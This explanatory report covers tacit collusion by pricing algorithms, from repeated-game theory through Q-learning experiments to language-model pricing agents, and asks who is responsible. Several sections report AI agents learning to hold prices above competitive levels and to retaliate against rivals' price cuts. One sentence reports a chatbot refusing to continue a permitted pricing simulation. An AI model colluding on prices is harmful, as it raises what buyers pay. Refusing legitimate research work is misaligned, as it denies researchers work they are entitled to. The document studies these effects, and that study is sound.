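# Tacit collusion by delegated algorithms, and who is responsible for the outcome

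## Tacit collusion and delegated decisions

In tacit collusion, rival sellers keep prices high by observing and reacting to each other, without any agreement. The formal economic theory of it dates from the 1960s and 1970s and treats sellers as people, or firms run by people. Sellers have since begun delegating pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of whom had automated their prices by 2015. The newest tools run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

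In simulations, pricing programs often reach high prices without being told to. Buyers then pay more, even though no manager chose the price or spoke to a rival. Tacit collusion between human managers is often lawful, so it is unclear what delegation changes, or whether anyone should be held responsible for the result. The economics comes first because it explains why high prices can survive among rivals.

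### Why a seller undercuts in a one-off market

Suppose two sellers offer similar products and each chooses a high or a low price for the coming period. The invented figures below show one seller's profit for each combination of prices.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 50 | 5 |
| Seller prices low | 90 | 20 |

If the two sellers compete only once, each earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. It earns 90 rather than 50 if the rival's price is high, and 20 rather than 5 if the rival's price is low. Both therefore charge the low price and earn 20, although each would have earned 50 if both had charged the high price. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The competitive price is the price in this one-shot equilibrium, and any price above it is supracompetitive.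 The monopoly price is the price that a single owner of both firms would set to maximize their joint profit.

Competitive prices can exceed cost. In the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues built, two sellers of slightly different products charge about 47 percent above cost in the one-shot equilibrium, and the markup under perfect collusion is roughly twice that. A large margin alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Scarcity can raise prices even in a perfectly competitive market. A seller may also have structural market power, which means the make-up of the market lets it charge high prices without coordination, as when supply is so short that buyers cannot do without its output.

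A price above the benchmark also does not prove that sellers coordinated. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor. Buyers then pay a supracompetitive price because of regulation. A seller could also set a high price on its own, but it normally does not, because it would lose money for as long as the other sellers kept their prices low. It needs some reason to expect that they will raise their prices too.

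### Why repetition changes the calculation

Sellers who compete repeatedly can base their future prices on current ones. In the simplest such strategy, described by Harrington, a seller starts at the high price and keeps charging it unless anyone goes lower, after which it charges the competitive price permanently. Economists call this a grim trigger. It is the harshest of the reward-punishment strategies, most of which eventually end the price war and return to the high price.

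Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period counts as 90 now.

With the figures above, undercutting brings 40 extra today, 90 in place of 50. It then costs 30 in every later period, because the seller earns 20 where it would have earned 50. The first lost 30 counts as 30δ today, the next as 30δ², and so on; the whole endless series adds up to 30δ/(1 − δ). High prices hold if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 40. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 30δ ≥ 40 − 40δ, hence 70δ ≥ 40, and so

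δ ≥ (90 − 50) / (90 − 20) = 40/70 ≈ 0.57.

The numerator is the one-time gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the fall in profit from the undercutter's best period to the price war that follows. A seller with δ = 0.5 values permanent high prices at 100 and an undercut at 110, so it undercuts. At δ = 0.6 the values are 125 and 120, so it keeps its price high. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.4, well below the 0.95 they wrote into their programs.

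A shorter price war deters less. If the low prices last only one period, the undercutter gains 40 and loses at most 30, so even a very patient seller would undercut. Two periods are enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least about 0.76. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the sellers would carry it out. It is credible here because the low price is each seller's best choice once the other has switched to it. Harrington compares the arrangement to a self-enforcing contract, which each party follows without a court because doing so is profitable.

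### Why faster repricing helps high prices survive

A "period" in this calculation is the time a seller needs to notice a rival's price and respond to it. Software shortens that time, which raises the discount factor per period.

Suppose a seller gives next year's profit half the weight of this year's. If prices change once a year, δ is 0.5, and the high price in the example collapses. If prices change monthly, δ is the twelfth root of 0.5, about 0.94, and if they change daily, it is above 0.99. Shorter periods reduce all the per-period profits in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.57. The seller is no more patient than before, but it profits from undercutting for only a month or a day instead of a year.

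Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note for the OECD, make the same point about computers: when rivals respond within seconds, a discounter gains hardly any extra sales. They add conditions, most of them familiar from merger control: the products should be similar, the sellers few, the entry barriers high, and the prices visible. Visible prices matter most for the argument about speed, because a program that reprices every minute still takes a month to respond to a rival's discount if the data arrive a month late.

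The minimum δ also rises with the number of sellers. Suppose the products are identical, the cheapest seller takes every customer, and a price war wipes out all profit. Then n sellers who split the monopoly profit equally need δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. Ezrachi and Stucke quote a maxim from the experimental literature that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, and they suggest that algorithms might extend it to markets with five or six. This is at least consistent with the formula, since a daily δ above 0.99 is well above all of these thresholds.

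But clearing the threshold only makes high prices possible. Permanently low prices are also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and a seller gains from a reward-punishment strategy only if it believes its rivals have adopted one. The hard part is moving from low prices to that shared expectation, which sellers in explicit collusion do by communicating. The standard definition of tacit collusion, from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), is the ability of a few sellers to coordinate even without an explicit agreement. One seller might raise its price and wait to see who follows. When people set the prices, this is slow and costly, because the seller loses customers while it waits. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that software can go through several such rounds before many customers have noticed.

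### The profit gain index

Researchers need a common scale to compare markets with different costs and demand. Most of them use some version of the profit gain index:

profit gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. If the two sellers in the example hand pricing to software and each earns 44 per period, the index is (44 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 0.8, which means they gain four fifths of the extra profit that monopoly would bring. The index falls below 0 if the sellers undercut each other until profits drop below the competitive level.

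The index depends on the benchmark used. The same profit of 44 would give an index of 0.88 if the benchmark were pricing at marginal cost, where profit is zero. Small positive values can also be artefacts. Calvano and colleagues let their programs choose among 15 prices, none of which matched the competitive price exactly, and rounding up to the next available price was enough to produce an index of about 0.12. Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so sellers can score close to 1 while charging noticeably less than a monopolist would. The index also doesn't show how the sellers achieved their profit.

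### What a firm hands over and what it keeps

Harrington opens his article with a story about two rival firms, which could be online booksellers. One manager, unhappy with her margins, buys a learning program that tests different pricing rules to find the most profitable. She does not understand how it works and cannot predict which rule it will settle on. She plans to watch it for a few months and then decide whether to keep it. The other firm's manager has done the same, and neither knew of the other's decision. Profits dip a little at first, then rise along with prices. Both managers consider the experiment a success and keep using the programs.

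A firm can delegate individual prices without delegating its pricing strategy. With older pricing software, a firm might write the rule itself ("match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus ten percent") and let the program apply it to set each price. A firm that uses a learning program also delegates the choice of strategy.

| Decision | After delegation to a learning program |
|---|---|
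| Each price or bid | Handed over |
| The strategy, including how to respond to rivals | Often handed over |
| The objective, such as long-run profit | Kept |
| The data the program receives, including rivals' prices | Kept |
| The choice of supplier | Kept |
| Limits, such as price caps or forbidden conduct | Kept |
| The power to stop or replace the program | Kept |

The same division appears outside retail. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) studies power generators that delegate their bidding to learning agents. The company still owns the plant and wants the profit, while the agent chooses what to offer the grid operator in each round.

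The control a firm keeps when it delegates pricing may be worth less than it looks. An objective such as "maximise profit" includes a choice about how much weight to give future profit, and that weight directly enters the repeated-game condition for collusion. In a classical learning program, somebody enters the weight as a number, the discount factor, which need not be related to the firm's own cost of capital. Fish and colleagues instead used instructions in ordinary language that asked for long-term profit, without any hint about how to get it. A firm that writes such an instruction has set how heavily the program weighs future profit, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

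Limits on pricing software help only if someone thought to set them beforehand. Without a sensible cap, such software once raised the Amazon price of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly genetics, to $23,698,655.93. That price was obviously a mistake, but a price 20 percent above the competitive level looks like good business. The manager in Harrington's story has no reason to use her power to stop the program, because the profits she watches rise when competition weakens. She could inspect the program, but that may not tell her much. Fish and colleagues note that language models are largely opaque even to their developers.

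Several parties share these decisions. The deployer is the firm that uses the program in a market on its own behalf, such as an airline or a bookseller. The supplier sells or runs the pricing, bidding or trading software, and often sets defaults that the deployer never changes. The model developer, such as OpenAI, trained the general-purpose AI model on which an agent runs. The marketplace is the venue where the sellers trade, and its rules determine how much they can see of each other. Amazon, for example, offers an interface that lets sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product, which allows the quick detection that a reward-punishment strategy needs. One company can hold more than one of these roles, and one supplier can serve many competitors. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, grants that outsourcing has an efficiency rationale but notes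 the concern that arises when competitors adopt the same third party's algorithm.

### Four ways software can be involved

In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, the competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) distinguish four scenarios by what the humans did. This early classification has become the usual one.

In the messenger scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. The US Department of Justice brought such a case in 2015 against David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers on the prices of posters on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes.

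In the hub-and-spoke scenario, competitors use the same third party. For example, they might all send their cost data to one supplier, which recommends a price to each of them. Each contract is between one firm and the supplier and may be harmless by itself, but several together can align prices across a whole industry.

In the predictable agent scenario, each firm designs its software to follow price increases and respond to cuts, knowing that rivals are probably doing the same. Ezrachi and Stucke use petrol stations to illustrate the change. If drivers see a price only when they reach the pump, a station that discounts can win customers and a reputation for low prices before the others respond. If every station's software sees every price at once, a station gains nothing by discounting because the others can respond immediately.

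In the autonomous machine scenario, which they call "Digital Eye", a firm gives a program a goal such as profit and lets it learn. The program may find that parallel high prices serve the goal best. Its designers regard this tacit collusion as one of many possible outcomes, and cannot tell when it would arise or how long it would last.

| Scenario | Evidence of an agreement | Evidence of intent |
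|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong | Hardly needed |
| Hub and spoke | Mixed | Helps to show the purpose of the shared algorithm |
| Predictable agent | None | May show motive and awareness |
| Autonomous machine | None | None |

Regulators still use this scheme. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority restated it in *AI and collusion* (2026), which labels the last scenario "Autonomous, complex AI systems". Most of what follows concerns the autonomous machine, because that scenario lacks both of the usual grounds for blame, an agreement and an intention.

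The distinction between a predictable agent and an autonomous machine is less sharp than the table suggests, because it depends on what the firm could foresee, and that changes over time. In 2017 a manager could dismiss the idea that a learning program would set high prices as speculation. Economists have since published many experiments in which learning programs did so, and a manager who has read them and buys such a program anyway looks more like the designer of a predictable agent. Language models also blur the distinction between rivals that use a common hub and rivals that use separate agents. Two rivals may run separate agents on the same developer's model, so the programs share an origin even though no hub pools the firms' confidential data or recommends their prices.

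### Two definitions of algorithmic collusion

Researchers use the phrase "algorithmic collusion" in a broad and a strict sense, and some of their disagreements come from this.

Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn proposed the broad sense of "algorithmic collusion" in a 2024 preprint because they thought a precise definition was premature. In this sense, algorithmic collusion, or more fully "autonomous algorithmic collusion", occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Fish and colleagues quote and adopt this definition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise applies the term to learned prices above the one-shot equilibrium. The definition requires only a supracompetitive outcome and the absence of a human design to produce it.

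In the strict sense, collusion depends on how firms keep prices high. By Harrington's (2019) definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a seller for keeping to the high price and punish it for abandoning that price. Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition and state that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Their main example is an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs can neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. They restricted output even more than programs that had a memory and valued future profits, which suggests that they had failed to learn what was profitable.

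Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) report that prices can reach collusive levels even when the firms' algorithms receive no information about competitors' prices. This result counts as collusion under the broad definition. It is doubtful whether it does under the strict one, because a program can hardly reward or punish prices it has no data on.

A buyer who pays too much may not care which definition applies. Calvano and colleagues think the difference matters in practice, since firms would soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimise. This seems too quick, because the managers in Harrington's story judge their software by whether profits rose, and both firms' profits do rise if both programs mistakenly price too high. A manager earning 44 can't tell from her sales figures that she could have had 90 for a while by undercutting. A competitor with a better program might find out, though, which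 is why the strict definition is useful. Prices that rest on a shared mistake fall once one seller learns to exploit it, whereas a reward-punishment strategy punishes a seller who undercuts.

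## How trial-and-error learning reaches high prices

Most of the early evidence on autonomous pricing algorithms comes from simulations of one simple method, Q-learning. Watkins proposed it in 1989 for a single decision-maker whose surroundings follow fixed rules. Economists later put several Q-learning programs into the same simulated market and recorded the prices they reached.

### One step of Q-learning

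A Q-learning program has a list of situations it can distinguish, called states, and a list of possible actions. In a pricing problem, the actions are prices, and the state can be the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the previous period. If each seller can choose among 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The program keeps a table with one row per state and one column per price, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

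Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards. In each period the program finds the row for the current state and normally charges the price with the highest Q-value. It then observes its profit and the new state, and revises the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state).

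The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest observation, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose the cell holds 5, the price earns a profit of 0.3, and the best cell in the next state holds 6. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15, the new observation is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. The revised value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

Only 0.3 of that 6 is profit earned now. The rest comes from the value of the next state, which is how a program with no concept of a rival can learn that undercutting reduces later profit. If a price cut tends to lead to states in which the other seller charges a low price, the cells for those states come to hold low values. Over many updates, those values lower the value of the price cut too.

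A pricing program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price that looked best so far, it might never try a better one. This is called exploration, and it usually becomes less frequent over time. Calvano and colleagues set the probability of a random price in period t at e^(−βt). With β = 0.000004, the value they studied most closely, two thirds of prices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

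When a single decision-maker learns in a stable environment, the Q-values converge to the correct values under known conditions. That guarantee fails when two programs learn at the same time, because each one's experiments change the problem the other is solving. Researchers have to run the programs to find out whether they settle, and at what prices.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

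The simulated market has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Customers can buy either product or neither, and a seller that raises its price slightly loses only some of them. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.9. Sellers choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The programs remember one period and start with the Q-values that would be correct if the rival priced at random. They have no other information about demand or about each other.

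Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended when the best price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, and nearly all sessions met this condition. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α with 100 values of β to make sure the result didn't depend on one particular setting. The average profit gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90 everywhere on this grid. At the setting they examined in detail, where random exploration alone visits each cell about 20 times, the index was 0.85.

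The programs were identical at the start, but they settled into different pricing patterns depending on how each session unfolded. In 28 percent of sessions, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price, and in 37 percent they charged constant but different prices. The rest ended in cycles, mostly between two pairs of prices.

A high price could still be a mistake, so the researchers calculated the best response to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, each program was playing the best response to the other, at least in the states that actually occurred. On average, the programs earned 0.2 percent less than the maximum available to them, so even a very clever competitor could have gained little by exploiting them once learning was over.

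### What happens after a forced price cut

The most important test in the paper examines why neither program undercuts the other. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first went back to its own in the next period.

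When one program was forced to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own. In sessions where both programs had settled at 1.78, the other program lowered its price by about 13 percent in the next period, to around 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

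The response to small price cuts suggests that the programs had learned to retaliate, and that prices were not only drifting back to a resting point. After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both went lower still in the next period. The program that had made the cut did so even though its rival's last price was high, which is hard to explain unless its learned strategy already allowed for the rival's retaliation. Settings that produced harsher retaliation also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

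These punishments are milder than the grim trigger, which never appeared in the experiment. Prices stayed above the competitive level even during the price war. Both programs were still trying random prices as they learned, so a grim trigger would have turned the first random price cut into a lasting price war. Only strategies that returned to high prices after a punishment could keep prices high.

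Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in several ways, one at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (main case) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
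| A competitor that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The index fell with more sellers partly because the researchers had not increased exploration to match the larger table, which has over 750,000 cells with four sellers. When they allowed for this with three sellers, the index rose to about 0.75. Random entry weakened collusion the most, making punishments mild and undercutting often profitable. This matters because real markets have entry and because, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, nearly all of the later literature still concerns two sellers.

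The sellers in the experiment also chose their prices at the same moment. In a model by Klein (2021), they take turns, so each price lasts two periods and each seller responds to its rival's current price. Klein's Q-learning programs also reached prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lets each program reprice at random moments and varies the chance that both do so together. The more often the Q-learning programs repriced together, the more they colluded, which suggests that random delays could reduce collusion.

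### Correlated errors

The programs in these experiments learn to retaliate. Other programs reach high prices even though they keep no record of past prices and so cannot retaliate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute this to a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling.

In an invented example, two sellers each earn 30 if both price high and 20 if both price low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 35 and the other earns 15. Each seller's program keeps one estimate for each price and updates only the estimate for the price it charged.

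Suppose both programs start at the high price. Each program's estimate of what that price earns settles near 30. Occasionally, one program tries the low price at random and earns 35, so its estimate for the low price slowly rises. Once that estimate passes 30, the program switches to the low price. Its rival now earns 15 at the high price and soon switches as well.

With both prices low, each program earns 20, and its estimate for the low price falls. Its estimate for the high price hardly changes, because it now seldom charges that price, and still reflects the time when both sellers charged it. Soon the high price looks better again, both programs return to it, and the cycle starts over.

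Each program experiments independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices. The programs therefore spend too much time charging the same price and too little time learning what undercutting would earn. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), which extends the model to programs that explore at different rates, this coupling appears when exploration is moderate. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

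Spontaneous coupling can affect more than prices. In a model of online advertising auctions, it leads bidders to divide the keywords among themselves, which would be market sharing in a human cartel. Hansen and colleagues' programs priced high without data on competitors' prices, but the programs' experiments were coordinated in time, whereas experiments in spontaneous coupling can be entirely random.

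### What a program learns from each sale

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, changed only whether the learning program learns about prices it didn't charge. Suppose a firm charges $7 and its rival charges $8. A program that learns only from its own action records the profit from charging $7, while one with a model of demand can also work out what it would have earned at $6 or any other price, and update its estimates for all those prices at once.

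The products in this market are identical, the cheaper seller serves everyone, the cost is 2 and the monopoly price is 10. The programs have no memory and give no weight to future profit, so the repeated-game reasons for high prices cannot apply. In all 100 runs, programs that updated their estimates for every price reached 2.13, a competitive price in this market, after about 105 periods. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged ended at a median of 8.34, and their lowest price in any run was 5.06.

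At 8.34 the two sellers split the market and each earns about 3.2 per period. Either could take all the customers and earn about 6.2 by charging ten cents less. But each seller's program has an outdated estimate of what that lower price earns. It tried the price earlier, when the rival charged even less and took every customer, so it recorded the price as earning nothing. Profit at the current price keeps matching the program's estimate, so nothing prompts the program to try the lower price again.

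More random experimentation lowered these prices only a little. Prices fell much further when the program was given the information that customers buy less when the price rises, which let it rule out some of its old estimates. With five sellers, prices stayed close to the competitive level even without this information.

Asker and colleagues expect real pricing software to fall between the two extremes, since even a shopkeeper draws conclusions about prices she did not charge. When they gave the programs a memory and made them value future profit, even those that updated their estimates for every price charged more than the competitive price, though much less than the other programs. A comparison with programs that had no memory showed that much of the excess did not come from punishment.

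### A fixed strategy against a program that minimises regret

Correlated errors and outdated estimates are failures to learn, and better software might fix them. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise even if both sellers maximise their profit and neither makes a threat.

Their argument relies on regret, a standard measure of how well a program learns. Regret is the profit that the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged, minus the profit the program earned. If the program earned 18,000 over 1,000 periods and the best fixed price would have earned 20,000, its regret is 2,000, or 2 per period. A program is called no-regret if its regret per period shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does.

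The no-regret property is often harmless when both sellers' programs have it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use one of the common no-regret methods. But suppose only the first seller uses one, and the second draws its price at random from the same distribution in every period. The second seller never responds to the first, so it cannot be making a threat.

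A simple case shows why prices stay high. Two sellers compete to sell one unit per period. Production costs nothing, prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. Competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose the second seller picks its price at random, with every price equally likely. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret program setting the first seller's price ends up charging about 0.5.

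Half of the time, the second seller's price is above 0.5, and the buyer pays the learning program's price of 0.5. The other half of the time, the buyer pays the second seller's price, which then averages 0.25. The average price paid is 0.375, and both sellers make money. Keeping its price high is worthwhile for the program because the second seller sometimes charges even more and loses the sale. If the second seller had always charged the same low price, the program would have learned to charge less.

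The second seller can do much better than choosing prices with equal probability. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate numerically that, with the best fixed distribution, the buyer pays on average about 74 percent of the monopoly price and the two sellers share the revenue about equally. They also prove that prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price whenever the second seller's strategy earns it at least as much as random pricing would, so it doesn't need to find the best distribution.

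A stricter kind of no-regret program has no "swap regret", which means that, in hindsight, its seller could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Against this program, no strategy available to the second seller does better than the best fixed distribution of prices, and the program is in turn a best response to that distribution. Neither firm is therefore making a mistake in its choice of software, since neither would gain noticeably by switching.

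The model favours high prices because total demand is fixed. Buyers never respond to a high price by buying less, so the monopoly price is the highest price allowed. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to ordinary markets. The model is still a counterexample to the view, held by Harrington and by Calvano and colleagues, that supracompetitive prices need either a reward-punishment scheme or a failure to optimise.

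### Why the absence of threats matters for responsibility

A human cartel needs a way to punish members who cheat, and investigators can look for it. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues behave similarly. When one program is forced to cut its price, the other retaliates, which makes cheating unprofitable. A firm that runs such a program is arguably using a threat, even if it did not write one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that a future law might prohibit programs that make threats, on the theory that a firm that commits to an algorithm also communicates what the algorithm will do.

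A law against retaliating for price cuts would miss the other ways that sellers reach high prices. A seller that draws its price from a fixed distribution doesn't respond when a rival undercuts it. In the memoryless programs studied by Asker and colleagues, a rival's price cut registers only as a lower profit than expected. Nothing in these programs resembles a cartel's enforcement, and the firms that own them could truthfully say so.

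Testing one firm's software alone would not help much either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility of a regulator requiring sellers to use methods that provably lead to competitive prices. The no-regret program in the example above would meet that requirement, because two copies of it produce competitive prices. The high price results from combining two programs chosen by different firms, and each firm could blame the other's choice.

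When programs reach high prices without threats, there is no agreement or punishment to object to, so if anyone is held responsible, it will probably have to be for engineering decisions. These include how much a program explores, whether it randomises, and whether it uses data on rivals' prices to work out what it could have earned by charging a different price. Each decision looks ordinary or slightly careless on its own, but somebody made it and could change it, and some of these decisions have known effects on prices.

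### Programs that trade in financial markets

Calvano and colleagues noted that prices change and trades occur much more often in financial markets than in shops, so millions of interactions could take place within days or hours, but warned that their model does not apply to those markets as it stands. Dou, Goldstein and Ji built a suitable model in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their Q-learning programs trade on private information about an asset's value. These traders profit most if they all hold back, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals their information.

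The programs learned to trade cautiously through two different mechanisms. The first is a reward-punishment strategy in which the programs trade cautiously until a movement in the market price suggests that someone has traded aggressively, and then trade aggressively themselves. This strategy fails when there is a lot of random trading, because the price is then not a clear enough signal of what others are doing. The second mechanism is a learning error that all the programs share. When an aggressive trade coincides with bad luck, the program records a low value for it in its table and stops trying it before good luck can correct the estimate. This happens less often to cautious trades, so all the programs come to favor them.

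Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second persists in noisy markets, where the first breaks down. So although noise makes it hard for human cartels to detect cheating, it does not protect against high profits that result from error.

### Are the high prices only a failure to learn?

The fact that programs can reach high prices without punishment supports an old objection to the whole literature, that programs charge too much because they have explored too little. Abada and Lambin tested this with programs that kept too little information to make threats. According to a summary by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, these programs reached supracompetitive prices only when their ability to explore was limited.

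In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues had already partly addressed whether the high prices came from poor learning. If so, high prices should also appear where collusion makes no sense. When they removed the programs' memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When they lowered the discount factor (δ), the profit gain index fell steadily, from over 0.80 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. Contrary to theory, the index rose a little at even lower values, and they attributed this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

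In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), the same four economists accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium. They call this spurious collusion. In their analysis, whether a program reaches high prices this way or learns a truly collusive strategy depends on how, and how much, it explores.

This helps to explain why short-sighted programs priced far above cost in the experiments of Asker and colleagues but almost competitively in those of Calvano and colleagues. The markets differed, but so did the amount of exploration. Asker and colleagues' basic programs settled within 5,000 periods, and the versions with added random experiments explored for twice as long as the basic ones had taken to settle. Calvano and colleagues' programs explored for hundreds of thousands of periods. The objection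 therefore holds for some experiments but not for the best-known one, where more exploration led to more equilibrium play and prices stayed high.

### How long the learning takes

That defence requires thorough exploration, which takes a very long time. At medium values of α and β, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if a period lasts an hour. A firm would have to charge random prices for much of that time.

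Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm can train its program in a simulation before using it, as developers do with game-playing programs. They tested the second idea by giving each trained program a new, equally experienced opponent. The profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old opponent. The index then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

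Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) ask why a firm would choose such a program at all. According to Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, they treat the choice of software as a game in itself. If a rival can exploit a Q-learning program while it is still learning, a rational firm would pick something else, and the collusive outcome would never arise. Den Boer and colleagues also found that firms might choose learning programs after all if the firms are patient or the programs learn fast enough.

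Frick tested a faster program, a soft actor-critic, in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. It replaces Q-learning's table with two neural networks, one that estimates the long-run value of a price and one that chooses prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning treats 1.50 and 1.54 as unrelated. The program can explore more where its estimates are poor. It aims to maximize average profit, so it needs no discount factor. The discount factor was an awkward feature of the older experiments, because even a δ of 0.99 per half-hour would mean that the firm gives practically no weight to profit a year ahead.

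The simulations ran for 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In some, the programs learned to punish a price cut for one period and then gradually raise their prices together. The average profit gain index was about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three. With four sellers, punishments took about twice as long to appear.

These results are weaker than the headline speed suggests. An index of 0.30 is below the 0.40 that uniformly random pricing would give in the same market. A forced price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of tests, compared with more than 95 percent for Q-learning. The share had been higher, 41 percent, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and a seller had little to gain from changing its price. So not all of the 36 percent is evidence of learned punishment. But when a price cut was profitable, it typically gained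 the seller only hundredths of a percent, so a firm might never notice the opportunity.

A result in one of Frick's footnotes may matter more for real markets. Proximal policy optimisation, which developers also use to fine-tune language models, reached a profit gain index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. It charged high prices unconditionally, without any punishment. The fastest learner in this comparison therefore did not collude under the strict definition. Agents built on language models reach high prices even sooner, because they can set prices without long training in the market.

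## How language-model agents reach high prices

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets, whereas a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about costs, customers and competitors. A firm can therefore describe the task to the model in a paragraph and get a plausible price on the first day.

### How a pricing agent works

Most experiments with such agents follow the design of Fish and colleagues. In each period, a short program sends the language model a text with four parts:

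1. instructions that state the goal, such as maximising the user's profit in the long run;
2. the cost of a unit, and a price above which nobody would buy;
3. the market history, with every seller's prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 periods;
4. two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote in the period before.

The model outputs its observations on the data, new versions of both files, and a price. The simulated market calculates how much each seller sold, the program adds the result to the history, and the next period begins.

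The notes matter because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Setting prices for a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers deleted them after every period.

This design removes two obstacles that make Q-learning programs impractical. The developer has already trained the model, so the firm doesn't have to charge random prices for years while a program learns. A language model can also work in many settings, whereas a Q-learning program's table fits only the market and opponent it was trained on. In the test with a single seller, GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the highest possible profit in nearly all periods after the first 100. Four other models available in 2023 did far worse. Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices in two of its three runs, once in period 2 and once in period 6. It wrote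 in one refusal that its advice might help to manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

### Two sellers and two instruction texts

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the market model used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a machine. They could communicate only through their prices. Each run lasted 300 periods, less than a year of daily repricing.

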